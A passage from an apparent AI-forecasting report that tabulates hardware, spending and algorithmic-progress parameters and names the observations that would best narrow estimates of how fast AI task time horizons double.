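| Rate of algorithmic progress | 1.5× to 64× a year | 18 to 9 months |
| Hardware growth, if algorithms improve on their own | 1.36× to 1.66× a year | 13 to 11 months |
| Whether algorithms follow compute | No or yes | 12 or 28 months |
| Hardware growth, if algorithms follow compute | 1.36× to 1.66× a year | 36 to 22 months |

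(In the first row, the effect of compute on capability varies with the rate of algorithmic progress, so that time horizons always double every seven months on the old trend. The other rows hold it at 0.454.)

The most valuable evidence is on whether algorithmic progress depends on compute, rather than on its exact rate. If it does, hardware data also become very valuable, because uncertainty about hardware growth then changes the doubling time by 14 months instead of about two. A forecaster who expects spending to keep growing for several years can leave hardware data until later.

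Hardware data would also matter a great deal for the ceiling in a twenty-year forecast, because the ceiling is hard to estimate from past prices. Measurements of energy per operation on the next few generations of chips would be more useful than another decade of price data, because a slowdown could show up in them before it affects prices.

Supply shocks are the other case. If a war or a trade ban doubled the price of AI chips, computing per dollar would fall by 0.3 orders of magnitude, more than three times the width of Epoch AI's interval for a year's growth. Monthly published data on the prices buyers actually paid would then help a forecaster far more than an accurate long-run trend, which would be of little use.

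Data on hardware are also easier to collect than data on algorithms. Epoch AI's price series ends in 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters were incomplete, and extending it requires no new experiments. Chip prices can be observed, at least in principle, whereas better data on algorithms require expensive training runs or cooperation from secretive companies.

The table below lists the main parameters of a model with a separate hardware variable.

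| Parameter | Present evidence | Gap | Observation that would fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of computing per dollar | 1.49× a year (1.36× to 1.66×) from chip sales in 2023–2025 | Only one full change of chip generation, and list or estimated prices | Prices paid for the next two generations, including during the memory shortage |
| Yearly volatility of hardware progress | 0.24 in natural logarithms, borrowed from transistors | Too few years of AI chip data | A sales-weighted price series of ten years or more |
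| Hardware ceiling | About 207 times the H100's energy efficiency for CMOS chips, uncertain by a factor of five either way | Technologies that could replace CMOS | Energy per operation on new chips, and a working replacement made at scale |
| Returns to chip research | Computing per dollar doubles about five times when cumulative research doubles | No sudden jump in research effort to learn from | Chip progress in the years after AI takes over a large share of design work |
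| Correlation between hardware and spending | Almost none; −0.5 to +0.5 is a reasonable range | Higher demand raises prices quickly and funds research slowly | Prices and research budgets through a full boom and slump in AI spending |
| Growth of spending | 3× to 4× a year at OpenAI and Anthropic | When investors will stop paying for more | Signed contracts for 2028 and later, compared with AI revenue |
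| Effect of compute on time horizon | An elasticity of 0.454, from two model families | Few long tasks, and no reasoning models | One family of reasoning models in several sizes, tested on tasks that take people days |
| Rate of algorithmic progress | About 3× a year, with published ranges from 1.5× to 64× | Post-training, better data and copying from larger models | Developers' figures for post-training compute, and old methods rerun with new data |
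| Dependence of algorithms on compute | 88% of past gains, extrapolated from small experiments | LSTM runs above 10^17 FLOP, and algorithms invented under scarcity | The same experiments at 10^22 FLOP, and progress at a developer that suddenly loses compute and can't copy |
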